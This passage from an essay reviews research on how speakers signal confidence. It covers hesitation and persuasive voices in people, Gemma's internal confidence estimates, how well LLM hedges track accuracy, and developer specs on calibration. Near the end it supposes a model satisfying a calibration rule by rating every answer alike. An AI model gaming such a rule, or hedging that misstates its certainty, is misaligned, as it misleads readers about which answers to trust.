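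In *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication*, Vuillaume, Martin and colleagues (2020) measured how much an observer learns about whether another person is right. They tested women in pairs. One woman heard two tones, pressed a key to say which was higher, and secretly rated her confidence. The other sat beside her and guessed the rating. The researchers then calculated how well each set of ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, using the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

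Women who did the task alone scored 0.60 with their own confidence ratings. Observers who could hear the tones scored 0.59, and those who couldn't scored 0.53. The women also scored 0.53 when they watched silent videos of themselves and judged how confident they had been.

An observer who hears the tones can tell how difficult the comparison is, and may need little information from the other person's behaviour. Observers who couldn't hear the tones relied heavily on response time, which accounted for about half of the link between their guesses and the other woman's confidence. But they could learn very little from response time about whether she was right, partly because the women's own confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The result also suggests that we may sometimes think we are reading a person when we are mostly judging the difficulty of the question.

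### Why it helps to have done the task

Koriat and Ackerman tested whether people interpret someone else's study time the way they interpret their own. They asked students to study pairs of words for as long as they liked and then predict how likely they were to remember each pair. The students remembered 83% of the pairs they had studied for a short time and 72% of those they had studied for longer, as the extra time didn't make up for the difficulty of the harder pairs. Their predictions were also lower for the pairs they had studied for longer.

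Other students watched a video of a woman studying word pairs and predicted what she would remember. They could see her face and hand but not the words. The researchers had edited the video so that she appeared to spend either five or ten seconds on each pair. Some students watched it before studying any pairs themselves, and others watched it afterwards. In a later experiment, a new group studied the pairs first but made no predictions about their own memory. The table gives the average predictions.

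| Prediction | After short study | After long study |
|---|---|---|
| Own memory | 75% | 54% |
| The woman's memory, with no experience of the task | 58% | 54% |
| The woman's memory, after studying and predicting their own memory | 70% | 53% |
| The woman's memory, after studying without making predictions | 61% | 56% |

The differences in the second and fourth rows weren't statistically significant. Students clearly treated longer study as a bad sign for the woman only after they had studied word pairs and predicted their own memory. Koriat and Ackerman think making predictions helped the students notice a connection they had been using without realizing it.

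The students' explanations support this. Of the 15 who watched the video first and said they had used study time, nine thought longer study meant worse memory and six thought the opposite. Among those who had already done the task and made predictions, 14 out of 15 thought longer study meant worse memory. The effect of experience was weaker in another experiment, where every pair consisted of unrelated words and none was obviously easy.

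In a similar experiment, reported in *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others* (Wei, Soderstrom and Meade, 2025), people who observed first thought that longer study led to better memory, while people who had already studied the pairs thought it led to worse memory.

Brennan and Williams's listeners needed no such practice because everyone has spent years answering questions and knows what it is like to search for a name. By contrast, few people have paid attention to how long they spend memorising word pairs, and most also believe that studying for longer helps. Wei and colleagues describe another experiment in which people learned how long someone had taken to come up with each word and expected that person to remember the words that took longer less well. People therefore seem to interpret a delay in producing an answer more readily than a delay in studying.

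The reason for the delay matters too. In *Judgments of Learning Depend on How Learners Interpret Study Effort*, Koriat, Nussinson and Ackerman (2014) led people to attribute another learner's study time either to the difficulty of the items or to her choice to spend longer on some than others. Their predictions depended on which explanation they had in mind. A long pause can similarly mean that a speaker is struggling or taking care, and its length alone doesn't show which.

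People interpret other people's delays partly from their own experience of the task. Someone who has done both kinds of arithmetic will find three seconds quick for 17 × 24 and worryingly slow for 2 + 2. A patient watching a radiologist study a scan doesn't know whether ten seconds is a long time. Language model users have a similar problem, since they have no experience of what makes a question hard for the model.

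### Hesitant executives

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Analysts notice when leaders say the future is … um, ah, bright* describes a study of earnings calls, in which executives present their company's results and answer questions from financial analysts. Daniela De la Parra and John Gallemore used machine learning to find hesitations in more than 16,000 hours of recordings from 1,700 companies.

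The study compared each executive's speech while answering questions with the same person's speech during the prepared remarks. This matters because some people often say "um", and others may be nervous or speaking a second language. When executives hesitated more than their prepared remarks would suggest, analysts' forecasts for the company later differed more from each other, even if the executives' words were positive. The analysts didn't necessarily become more pessimistic, which makes sense if they interpret hesitation as a sign that the future is unclear rather than bad.

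De la Parra and Gallemore conclude that analysts hear the doubt and respond to it. They may be right, but if a company's future is hard to predict, its executives could hesitate and its analysts could disagree even if the analysts ignored the hesitations. More varied forecasts also aren't necessarily more accurate. Comparing analysts who listened to a call with analysts who read a transcript without the hesitations would help test this conclusion. If only the listeners' forecasts became more varied, the likely cause would be how the executives sounded.

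## When do the cues mislead or get faked?

A speaker who says in a brisk, steady voice that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 may be sincerely mistaken or may be bluffing. Only the bluffer has doubts that their voice could reveal. Listeners also mistakenly hear doubt in people who hesitate or raise their pitch for some other reason.

### Why people believe confident speakers

Trusting confident people is a rule of thumb that psychologists call the confidence heuristic. It works well if speakers want the listener to get the right answer and are surer of things they have good evidence for. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested it under those conditions in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, paying pairs of students to agree on an answer.

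In the first of three experiments, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a composite picture like those police make from a witness's description, and couldn't see their partner's. One partner's composite closely resembled a photograph and the other's didn't. They talked for up to two minutes and then chose separately. Both earned 40p if they picked the right face, 20p if they agreed on a wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed. The partner with the better composite prevailed on 61% of trials and the other partner on 32%.

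The second experiment used an easier task, in which 82 people judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. Better evidence raised their average confidence from 68 to 84 out of 100. The better-informed partner prevailed on 86% of trials and the other on 8%.

These differences are very large, but confidence may not explain all of them. The less informed partner had a target midway between the two shapes and so had little reason to argue. Someone willing to accept any suggestion, however timid, would have produced the same result.

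Pulford and colleagues expected the heuristic to work less well without voices and faces, so in the third experiment some pairs talked in person and others used instant messaging. The researchers found no detectable difference between the two. But people using instant messaging can still see who suggests an answer first, and the better-informed partner did so on 73% of trials. People who more often suggested an answer first also persuaded their partners more often, even when their evidence was weak (a correlation of 0.43). Among people with weak evidence, those with more dominant personalities also prevailed more often. Being quick and forceful may therefore help people persuade others when their evidence is weak, although the researchers didn't control who answered first.

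The heuristic goes wrong when a speaker is surer than the evidence justifies. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. His confidence made him seem more knowledgeable, and in the last experiment it also affected how many correct calls they thought he had made.

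An adviser who says 70% when the chance is 70% is accurate, but students seem to have mistaken this for ignorance. But *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation is very certain.

### Sounding sure on purpose

People can also make themselves sound more confident than usual. Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, asked ordinary speakers to read a favourable review aloud twice without changing the words, once normally and once in a way that might persuade a listener. Each listener then heard one recording.

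The table gives most effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings. With a d of 0.2, a random listener to the persuasive version would give a higher rating than a random listener to the normal version about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

| Experiment | Listeners | Effect on how confident the speaker seemed | Effect on the listener |
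|---|---|---|---|
| TV review, with some listeners told that the speaker was paid | 713 | 0.22 | 0.15 (opinion of the TV) |
| TV review, with some speakers admitting they wanted to persuade | 1,104 | 0.19 | 0.18 (opinion of the TV) |
| Speakers' own review of a task | 1,086 | 0.32 | 0.28 (opinion of the task) |
| Speakers' own review of a task, followed by a choice | 1,313 | 0.49 | 81% chose the task, compared with 76% |

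The effects on opinion are small. The last experiment used only two speakers, whom Van Zant and Berger chose partly because they changed their volume in a typical way and changed little else, so its larger effect on apparent confidence may not apply to most people.

A persuasive voice still worked when listeners knew that the speaker was trying to persuade them. They liked the TV less when they learned that the reviewer was paid or wanted to persuade them, but the persuasive voice helped about as much as it did without that information. In the third experiment, listeners were more likely to say that speakers using a persuasive voice were obviously trying to persuade them, but the voice was still effective. Speakers who tried to write more persuasively were just as noticeable and gained nothing from it.

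Van Zant and Berger think the voice persuades by making speakers seem confident without making them seem insincere. Speakers reported trying harder to convey confidence (6.4 versus 4.9 on a seven-point scale in the third experiment). Most of the voice's effect on opinions disappeared once the researchers controlled for how confident the speaker seemed. But listeners rated the TV and its reviewer in the same session, so anyone who liked the TV for other reasons may also have rated the reviewer as more confident.

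Speakers trying to persuade talked more loudly and varied their volume more, and listeners responded to both. The speakers also raised their pitch, which had no detectable effect on opinions. They did not reliably change their pitch at the very end of the recording, although a final rise or fall was one of the better guides to confidence when Goupil and Aucouturier tested people alone. They may not have known that final pitch mattered. They were also reading finished sentences aloud, so they may have had no doubtful rise to suppress. Even a deliberate fall might not have helped much. *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion* (Vaughan-Johnston et al., 2024) reports that a fall makes speakers sound confident but makes them more persuasive only under some conditions.

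### Becoming overconfident before persuading others

A speaker who has come to believe an exaggerated claim doesn't need to fake confidence in it. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves partly because it makes them better at deceiving others. *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2017) tested this with 288 people in Munich.

Participants had ten minutes to solve up to 15 visual puzzles from an intelligence test. The researchers put them in groups of four and told half of them that they could later earn 15 euros by convincing an interviewer, face to face, that they had scored in the top two of their group. Everyone then estimated their own chance of being in the top two. Nobody else would see these estimates, and the payment rule rewarded honest ones.

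Half of the participants must be in the top two, so their estimates should average 50%. People who expected to persuade someone gave significantly higher estimates than those who didn't. Schwardmann and van der Weele's 2016 draft, written before they added some later sessions, described the first group as 50% more overconfident, meaning that their estimates exceeded an accurate one by 50% more than the other group's did. In a pilot with 32 people, the averages were 65% and 54%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

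The effect was stronger among people who thought that confidence would help them in the interview, which supports Trivers's explanation. Schwardmann and van der Weele found no evidence that people were trying to feel less guilty about lying or were just thinking wishfully. *Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2020) also found that people overestimated their test performance more when they expected to persuade others. When they could look for feedback, they searched in ways likely to bring them good news.

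Showing that confidence itself persuades is harder, because confident people may also be more attractive or outgoing. Schwardmann and van der Weele therefore used chance to vary confidence. After participants first estimated their chance of being in the top two, each saw a ball drawn from one of two virtual urns. The urn for people in the top two held 15 black balls and five red ones, and the urn for everyone else held five black and 15 red. A black ball should raise a 50% estimate to 75%, and a red one should lower it to 25%. Two people with the same score could draw different colours and so go into their interviews with different levels of confidence.

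People whose confidence had risen in this way were more persuasive. They also made bigger claims about themselves, but the effect remained after the researchers controlled for what people said, so the interviewers must have responded partly to how they said it. This seems to conflict with Goupil and Aucouturier's suggestion that an overconfident person's voice may be more reliable than their words. Perhaps people's voices reveal when they can't remember a word but not when they are wrong about their own intelligence, because they don't have to reassess their intelligence in each interview.

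### What happens when confident speakers are wrong

One reply to these findings is that listeners eventually recognize overconfident people. In earlier experiments with imaginary eyewitnesses, Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues found that a mistake badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but damaged a cautious one's less. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested whether this also happens when listeners stand to gain from being accurate.

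In one study, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. An adviser, who had supposedly seen the whole body, then gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, and participants could revise their guesses. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time.

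Confidence raised accurate advisers' credibility from 3.67 to 4.00 out of 5 and lowered inaccurate advisers' from 2.84 to 2.23. The confident adviser who was always wrong was rated lowest, as the reply predicts. But participants followed accurate advisers more than inaccurate ones, and the adviser's confidence made no clear difference in either case. They may not have ignored the confident inaccurate adviser's advice any more than the cautious inaccurate adviser's.

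In a second study with 377 people, some participants received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, some received none, and some had to pay for feedback. The table shows how far participants moved on average from their own guess towards the adviser's, where 100% means adopting the adviser's guess completely.

| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
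| None | 93% | 60% |
| For a price | 77% | 54% |

The difference with free feedback wasn't statistically significant, but the other two differences were. Without feedback, participants followed confident advisers much more closely, whether those advisers were right or wrong.

The results were more worrying when participants had to pay for feedback. It cost one lottery ticket, when they could earn at most two per photograph, and they bought it only 22% of the time. An adviser's confidence, besides persuading participants, discouraged them from finding out whether it was justified. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one, even though the confident advisers most needed checking.

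Sah and colleagues also made their bad advisers unusually easy to catch. If a well-calibrated adviser is 95% sure of each of five answers, the chance that all five are wrong is about three in ten million. A more ordinary overconfident adviser might say 95% but be right 75% of the time. After five answers, that adviser still has a 24% chance of a perfect record, while a well-calibrated adviser has a 23% chance of at least one mistake. After 20 answers, the overconfident adviser will have made five mistakes on average and the well-calibrated one only one. To notice that difference, a listener would need to remember all 20 answers and how sure the adviser had seemed about each, and learn which were right.

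The last of these is difficult if the adviser never said how sure they were. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) describes five experiments in which participants compared a confident person with a cautious one and then learned how each had performed. Participants preferred the confident person at first. If that person had expressed confidence in words and then performed badly, they came to prefer the cautious one. But if the person had shown confidence only through their manner, participants still preferred them after learning that they had performed badly.

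Tenney and colleagues' explanation is that nonverbal confidence is deniable. Nobody can say whether a loud voice in a meeting meant 60% or 95%, or which of the speaker's claims it applied to. The penalty returned when the confident manner clearly concerned a claim that could turn out to be false. Answering "1859" promptly and flatly at a pub quiz is fairly close to that case, because the confidence clearly applies to the date and someone soon reads out the right answer. That makes it much easier to discredit than a colleague's general air of authority.

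### Why the cues don't expose liars

Listeners who can't check the facts are bad at telling when a speaker is bluffing. Bond and DePaulo's review of lie-detection research found an average accuracy of about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Suppose half of a set of statements are lies, and a listener correctly judges 54% of the lies and 54% of the truths. When this listener judges a statement to be a lie, the chance that it is one rises only from 50% to 54%. That multiplies the odds by less than 1.2, whereas the long pause in the earlier invented example tripled the odds that an answer was wrong.

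This is less surprising if the cues come mainly from searching memory, because a liar who has prepared a story has little to search for, while an honest witness may struggle to remember. An unsure speaker also sounds much like a lying one, so the listener may suspect the wrong person.

Schwardmann and van der Weele mention some physical signs that reliably accompany lying, such as wider pupils, but a listener across a table can hardly measure them. They also describe how Belot and van de Ven criticised lie-detection experiments for giving people too little reason to lie well or catch liars. When Belot and van de Ven ran their own face-to-face interviews, buyers identified fraudulent sellers more often than chance. Higher stakes may therefore help somewhat, though doing better than chance is a low standard.

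### Honest speakers who sound unsure

Listeners can judge the same cue differently in women and men. In *Gender stereotypes and social perception of vocal confidence is mitigated by salience*, Roche, Asaro and colleagues (2023) studied answers that ended on a rising pitch. Earlier work had found that both women and men use this rise when they lack confidence, but that listeners rate women as less confident overall, especially when women use the rise.

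To remove other differences between speakers, the researchers lowered women's recordings to a male pitch range. About 90 American students heard one female voice and one male-sounding one, and judged the female voice less confident when both used a rising pitch. Another group of about 110 heard four female voices and four male-sounding ones, and rated the two sets equally confident.

Roche and colleagues think that listeners rely on stereotypes when they have little other information, and stop when they hear many women and men using the cue in the same way. This is encouraging, but the single voice may have been unusual, and one unusual voice has less effect among four. Most of the listeners were also women. If Roche and colleagues are right, bias should be worst when a listener hears a single unfamiliar speaker, as in a job interview.

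*Processing of prosodic cues of uncertainty in autistic and non-autistic adults* (Bellinghausen, Schröder and colleagues, 2024) tested whether autistic people hear doubt differently. The researchers played answers from a synthetic voice to 28 autistic and 28 non-autistic adults, varying its pauses, hesitations and intonation. Both groups reliably heard different levels of uncertainty. The autistic listeners rated the answers as somewhat less uncertain, but the difference was significant only when the researchers combined the ratings for all the cues.

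These results don't support the idea that autistic adults can't hear doubt. With 28 people in each group, the study could have missed a difference between the groups in how strongly they hear it. It also couldn't show which group was more accurate, because a synthetic voice has no confidence of its own for listeners to judge.

People who stammer may pause about as often before right answers as before wrong ones. If so, their pauses don't indicate whether an answer is right. A listener who assumed they had the pausing habits in the earlier invented example would still lower the estimated chance of a right answer from 70% to 44% after a pause.

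Second-language speakers can sound less certain or more certain than they are. They may pause to find a word even when they know the fact, or they may fail to mark real doubt, as Velthuizen's Dutch speakers did when their doubtful answers in unfamiliar Italian lacked the usual rise. Comparing people with their own normal speech, as De la Parra and Gallemore did with executives, deals with much of the first problem but not the second, because listeners can't adjust for a cue that is absent.

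### What is hard to fake

People can easily fake a loud voice, and Van Zant and Berger's speakers did so well enough to change some opinions. But they were all reading aloud, so they had no delay to hide while they searched for an answer. Faking confidence is harder when someone asks an unexpected question, because the speaker has to find the answer first.

A speaker can say the first thing that comes to mind instead of searching for an answer, but she will be somewhat less accurate. In the earlier example, 14 of the 32 answers that followed a long pause were right. If she guesses immediately on those 32 questions and gets only eight right, she sounds equally sure every time, but her total falls from 70 to 64 out of 100. A listener who still expects her prompt answers to be right 82% of the time will trust her far too much.

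A prompt answer is hard for people to fake only because faking it leads to more mistakes. That may deter a quiz player whose team is keeping score, but not a salesman whose customers never check. It also doesn't hinder someone who has rehearsed the answer or already believes it.

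## Does a language model register how sure it is, and do its words say so?

A hesitant quiz player doubts the date before she says "um". A language model's words can reveal doubt in a similar way only if its computation already contains an estimate of whether the answer is right. Psychologists have described two ways a decision-maker could form such an estimate, and researchers have recently tested which one fits a language model.

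### Two accounts of confidence

First-order accounts hold that confidence comes from the same internal evidence as the decision, while second-order accounts hold that it comes from a separate evaluation of the decision. Fleming and Daw, in *Self-evaluation of decision-making*, compare the two using the example of a person who must say whether something is moving left or right.

Suppose both directions are equally likely, and the person's visual system produces a number that averages +1 for rightward movement and −1 for leftward movement, with a standard deviation of 1. The person says "right" whenever the number is above zero. If it is +0.2, the chance that "right" is correct is about 60%, and a first-order confidence rating is that same 60%. Because the same number determines both the answer and the rating, the rating can never fall below 50%, so the person can be unsure of an answer but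 can never conclude that it was probably wrong.

Real people do think that, often just after pressing the wrong key. A model can allow for this by letting evidence keep arriving after the decision. If a second number of −0.8 comes in, the total evidence favours leftward movement, and confidence in "right" falls to about 23%. Fleming and Daw's second-order model uses one stream of evidence for the decision and another, partly independent stream for confidence. It also treats the person's own answer as evidence about what the first stream contained. The calculation is the same as for judging somebody else's answer, much as the observers in Vuillaume and colleagues' experiment did when they heard the tones themselves.

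Conversely, the ability to judge a decision can be impaired more than the ability to make it. People with blindsight, which is caused by damage to the visual part of the brain, can guess well above chance what is in front of them but have little idea which guesses were right.

In a language model, a first-order estimate of confidence would come from the token probabilities that produced the answer. A second-order estimate would come from a fresh assessment of how well the answer fits the question.

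### What Gemma stores after an answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for such an estimate inside Gemma 3 27B, a model with public weights from their employer, Google DeepMind. They studied verbal confidence, a model's own statement of how sure it is. After Gemma answered trivia questions, the researchers gave it each question again with its answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate the answer, without any reasoning, in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Gemma got 77% of 7,858 questions right, and its ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71.

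Gemma might compute its rating only when the request arrives, or it might form an estimate while processing the answer and retrieve it later. At each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them through 62 layers. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. Activations at the line break after the answer can therefore reflect the question and answer but not the request, so any estimate stored there can't be a response to the request. However, the prompt opens by announcing a question and an earlier answer, which might hint that some kind of review is coming.

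The researchers began with steering, which means pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction. They used the direction that distinguished high-confidence trials from low-confidence ones. A push towards high confidence at the line break raised the rating Gemma then gave, and a push the other way lowered it, although the question and answer hadn't changed. The same push at the next token had no effect.

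In the patching experiment, the researchers first replaced the activations of the answer with averages from 100 other trials. This removed the information about what Gemma had answered, and its confidence rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at one token and one layer. Restoring them at the line break brought back about 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token brought back none.

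These two experiments leave open the possibility that the line break stores the answer itself, from which Gemma later works out a rating. To test this, the researchers swapped activations between trials. Suppose Gemma gives a high confidence rating to "form" as the word for a hare's nest, but a low one to its answer to another question. Copying the line-break activations from the low-confidence trial into the hare trial leaves the hare question and answer in the prompt. If those activations held only the other answer's content, the swap might disrupt the rating, but the effect wouldn't depend on how confident Gemma was in the other answer. The swaps showed that it did, because activations from low-confidence trials lowered high ratings and activations from high-confidence trials raised low ones. Both effects were larger than the disruption from swapping two trials with similar confidence.

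The researchers also blocked some tokens from drawing on others. Gemma produces its rating from the last token of the prompt. With a short prompt, blocking that token's access to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking its access to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. So Gemma seems to retrieve an estimate it has already made instead of assessing the answer again. With the full prompt, blocking access to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information can also reach the last token through the hundred or more tokens in between.

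### Why token probabilities don't explain the ratings

Token probabilities predicted Gemma's ratings poorly, which suggests that the ratings are not just a readout of those probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the probabilities of the answer's tokens in six ways, including their average, their lowest value and the value for the first token. Together, these explained 10% of the variation in the ratings. Adding the activations at the line break raised that figure by 38 percentage points.

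The researchers also steered, patched and averaged out the activations at the token just before the answer, from which Gemma produces the answer's first word, but none of this affected the rating. Gemma therefore seems to base the rating on an assessment it makes once the answer is complete. This could help when a correct answer has several wordings, such as "Britain" and "the UK". The probability may be split between them, but an assessment of the finished answer needn't count that split as doubt.

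This is strong evidence against the simplest first-order account, but weaker evidence for a full second-order one. The six summaries cover only the tokens Gemma printed, so they leave out the probability it gave to rival answers. Most of the results would also fit a confidence estimate that kept drawing on the same evidence after the answer, as in the example where a second number arrived.

Gemma's separate assessment of its confidence, given in its stated ratings, distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones slightly less well than its average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Kumaran and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that choosing an answer can inflate a model's confidence in it, as happens with people.

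Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma when it answered mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They had suppressed written reasoning in these experiments, so they also tested Magistral Small, which writes a reasoning trace before it answers. Patching and swapping at the line break again changed the ratings, but averaging out the activations there had no effect. Information about confidence was spread through the trace, especially towards its end, so Magistral could probably retrieve it from elsewhere.

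All three models are far smaller than today's leading ones, and outsiders can't run these experiments on a model whose activations the developer keeps private. The researchers also didn't test how the results are affected by small changes in wording or by a prompt that tells the model to sound certain.

### Hedges in ordinary answers

Few people ask a chatbot to rate its own answer, so most users would learn of its uncertainty only from hedges in the answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, on multiple-choice questions. With a plain prompt, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt.

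When the researchers asked the models to express confidence or doubt, the models did so far more often, but they expressed certainty more than doubt. Answers with phrases such as "I'm confident" were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, while guessing would have scored 25%. The wording therefore gave some indication of accuracy, but a reader who trusted the confident answers would have been wrong almost half the time.

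In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on newer models. They collected human ratings of how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, and used the ratings to train a small program that scores how confident any answer's wording sounds. The table gives the AUROC of several models on SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions. The researchers counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence.

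| Model | Wording of a normal answer | Wording after an instruction to hedge when unsure | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

GPT-5's normal wording didn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and instructing it to hedge barely changed that. But its numerical confidence scores were fairly informative, so it had information about its accuracy that its wording didn't convey. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges were very informative once the researchers asked for them, but its confidence scores were no better than chance. Some of the improvement after the instruction may come from models refusing more questions rather than hedging better.

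How someone asks can therefore change how well a model appears to judge its own certainty. A model that hedges poorly may still have a useful estimate of how likely it is to be right, and one good result may not mean that the model's statements are reliable in general.

### Whether "probably" keeps its meaning

Tao and colleagues scored hedges by how people understand them, but a model might use them differently. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% sure, people would misread it at first but could learn how it uses the word, as they do with a familiar speaker. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions to see whether each model consistently uses a given hedge for the same level of confidence.

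They measured confidence by asking a model the same question repeatedly and calculating the share of new answers that didn't contradict the original. They averaged this share over all the sentences containing a given hedge. If a model writes "I think" in three sentences, and 90%, 60% and 60% of its new answers are compatible with them, "I think" has a value of 70% for that model on those questions. This measure differs from Gemma's stored estimate, and a model that keeps repeating the same mistake will count as confident.

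Within one set of questions, a hedge's value was fairly stable. For GPT-5, the values differed from the confidence of new sentences by 11 percentage points on average. When Liu and Cohan applied the values to a different set of questions, the average error rose to 26 points. In most models, a hedge's value also tended to be higher on question sets where the model was more accurate. A reader who had learned what "probably" meant in a model's answers about popular history would therefore misjudge it in answers about advanced mathematics.

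Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the models, seemed much steadier, with errors of 8 and 12 points, but its hedges all had very similar values, which makes it easy to predict what each one means. The spread was only about 8% of the average, so if the average value was 80%, hedges typically differed from it by about six points.

Most models ranked their expressions in a similar order from one set of questions to another, but largely because of the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average correlation between rankings was 0.86 when Liu and Cohan counted not hedging as an expression, and 0.39 when they left it out. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from whether it writes "probably" or "possibly".

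Liu and Cohan also told four of the models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this makes models' hedges fit human expectations better, but here it made the values of different hedges even more alike.

### Imitating human doubt

Ulmer and colleagues explain that people hedge to be polite, particularly to someone of higher status, and to avoid blame if they turn out to be wrong, as well as to report uncertainty. Listeners also interpret hedges differently. Across several studies, people took "possible" to mean a probability of anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

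Numbers look more precise than words, but speakers usually round them, so someone who says 65% probably doesn't mean to exclude 63%. A chatbot that reports 63.4% suggests a precision its estimate may not have.

Models seem to have picked up some of these social habits. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imaginary settings. In a neutral setting, most models expressed confidence only in words, only in numbers, or not at all. When a model played a citizen addressing a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. Calibration also varied greatly between settings.

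These were instructions to play a part, and a model that plays a nervous citizen well should sound nervous. The experiment therefore can't show how often hedges mislead people in ordinary conversations, but it does show that a model's expressed doubt can change a great deal even when the question stays the same.

The text that models learn from may also influence how they hedge. Ulmer and colleagues found that the number 100 is especially common in percentages in newspaper articles, where people often say they are 100% certain, while 50 is more common in books and on Reddit than in scientific papers. Expressions that were common in a range of texts also tended to be common in the models' answers. The researchers couldn't confirm that the models had trained on those particular texts, but a model may use one phrase rather than another partly because that phrase was more common in its training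 data.

Ulmer and colleagues recommend that models imitate human ways of expressing doubt, which they call anthropomimetic uncertainty. They argue that people will treat chatbots as somewhat human whatever developers do, so chatbots should express uncertainty in a way people can interpret. They don't want chatbots to copy every human habit. Individuals differ in what they mean by "likely", but each person tends to use the word consistently, and Ulmer and colleagues want models to be consistent too.

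This is sensible, but it would mainly help readers understand a model's estimate and wouldn't make the estimate more accurate. It could do harm if a model learned to express doubt naturally but at the wrong times, because readers would then take "I think" as information about the answer when it reflected only the model's style.

### When the wording changes the confidence

A model's words may also affect its confidence. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* by having seven models write out their reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen option, then used regression to find which words and phrases in the reasoning were associated with higher or lower confidence.

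In one model, "really stuck" went with much lower confidence, as one might expect. But "options hmm" went with higher confidence, and "uh", "um" and "I am unsure" weren't among the influential phrases. Their absence may be weak evidence about doubt, since people rarely write "um" and models learn mostly from writing. Other influential phrases, such as "km upstream", probably mark a type of mathematics problem rather than affecting confidence themselves.

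To test whether certain phrases inflate a model's confidence, the researchers told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. Average calibration error fell in six of the seven models, for example from 0.42 to 0.33 in Nemotron. But it also fell in five of the seven when the researchers told the models to use the phrases, which should have raised it if the phrases inflate confidence. Perhaps any extra instruction about wording changes how these models reason. One model's accuracy also rose from 27% to 50% when it avoided the phrases, so the instruction clearly changed more than its confidence.

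In a further test, the researchers avoided this problem by making the phrases less likely as the model wrote, instead of giving it an instruction. This reduced calibration error in several of the five models they tested and generally didn't harm accuracy. Wording with little bearing on the answer therefore seems to change how confident some models are in it, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Something similar may happen in people, if noticing their own hesitation makes them less sure.

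### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version included "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, meaning a default that other instructions can override. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August 2026 revision added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models.

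Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which plays a central part in training its Claude models. Under the constitution, Claude should have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning" (quoted in *Model Integrity and Character*). Calibration is one of several parts of honesty in the document. Anthropic says it cares so much about honesty because people need to be able to trust what AI systems say about themselves and the world as those systems become more capable and influential (quoted in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*).

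Measured behaviour has fallen well short of these aims. OpenAI released GPT-5 several months after "Express uncertainty" appeared in the Model Spec, but in Tao and colleagues' test, the wording of its normal answers didn't indicate whether they were right. Instructing it to hedge when unsure hardly helped. Claude Sonnet 4 did somewhat better by default and much better with the instruction, but it came out before the 2026 constitution, so its results aren't evidence of whether that document works. Liu and Cohan tested no Claude models. Newer models may follow the rules more closely, and running the same test on them, with and without an instruction to hedge, would show whether they do.

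A model could satisfy a rule about calibration by rating every answer alike, as Ana did in the quiz, but this wouldn't help anyone find the wrong answers. A rule that also required more doubt about wrong answers than right ones would be closer to what readers need, though harder for a model to follow.

### Why a stated confidence is a report

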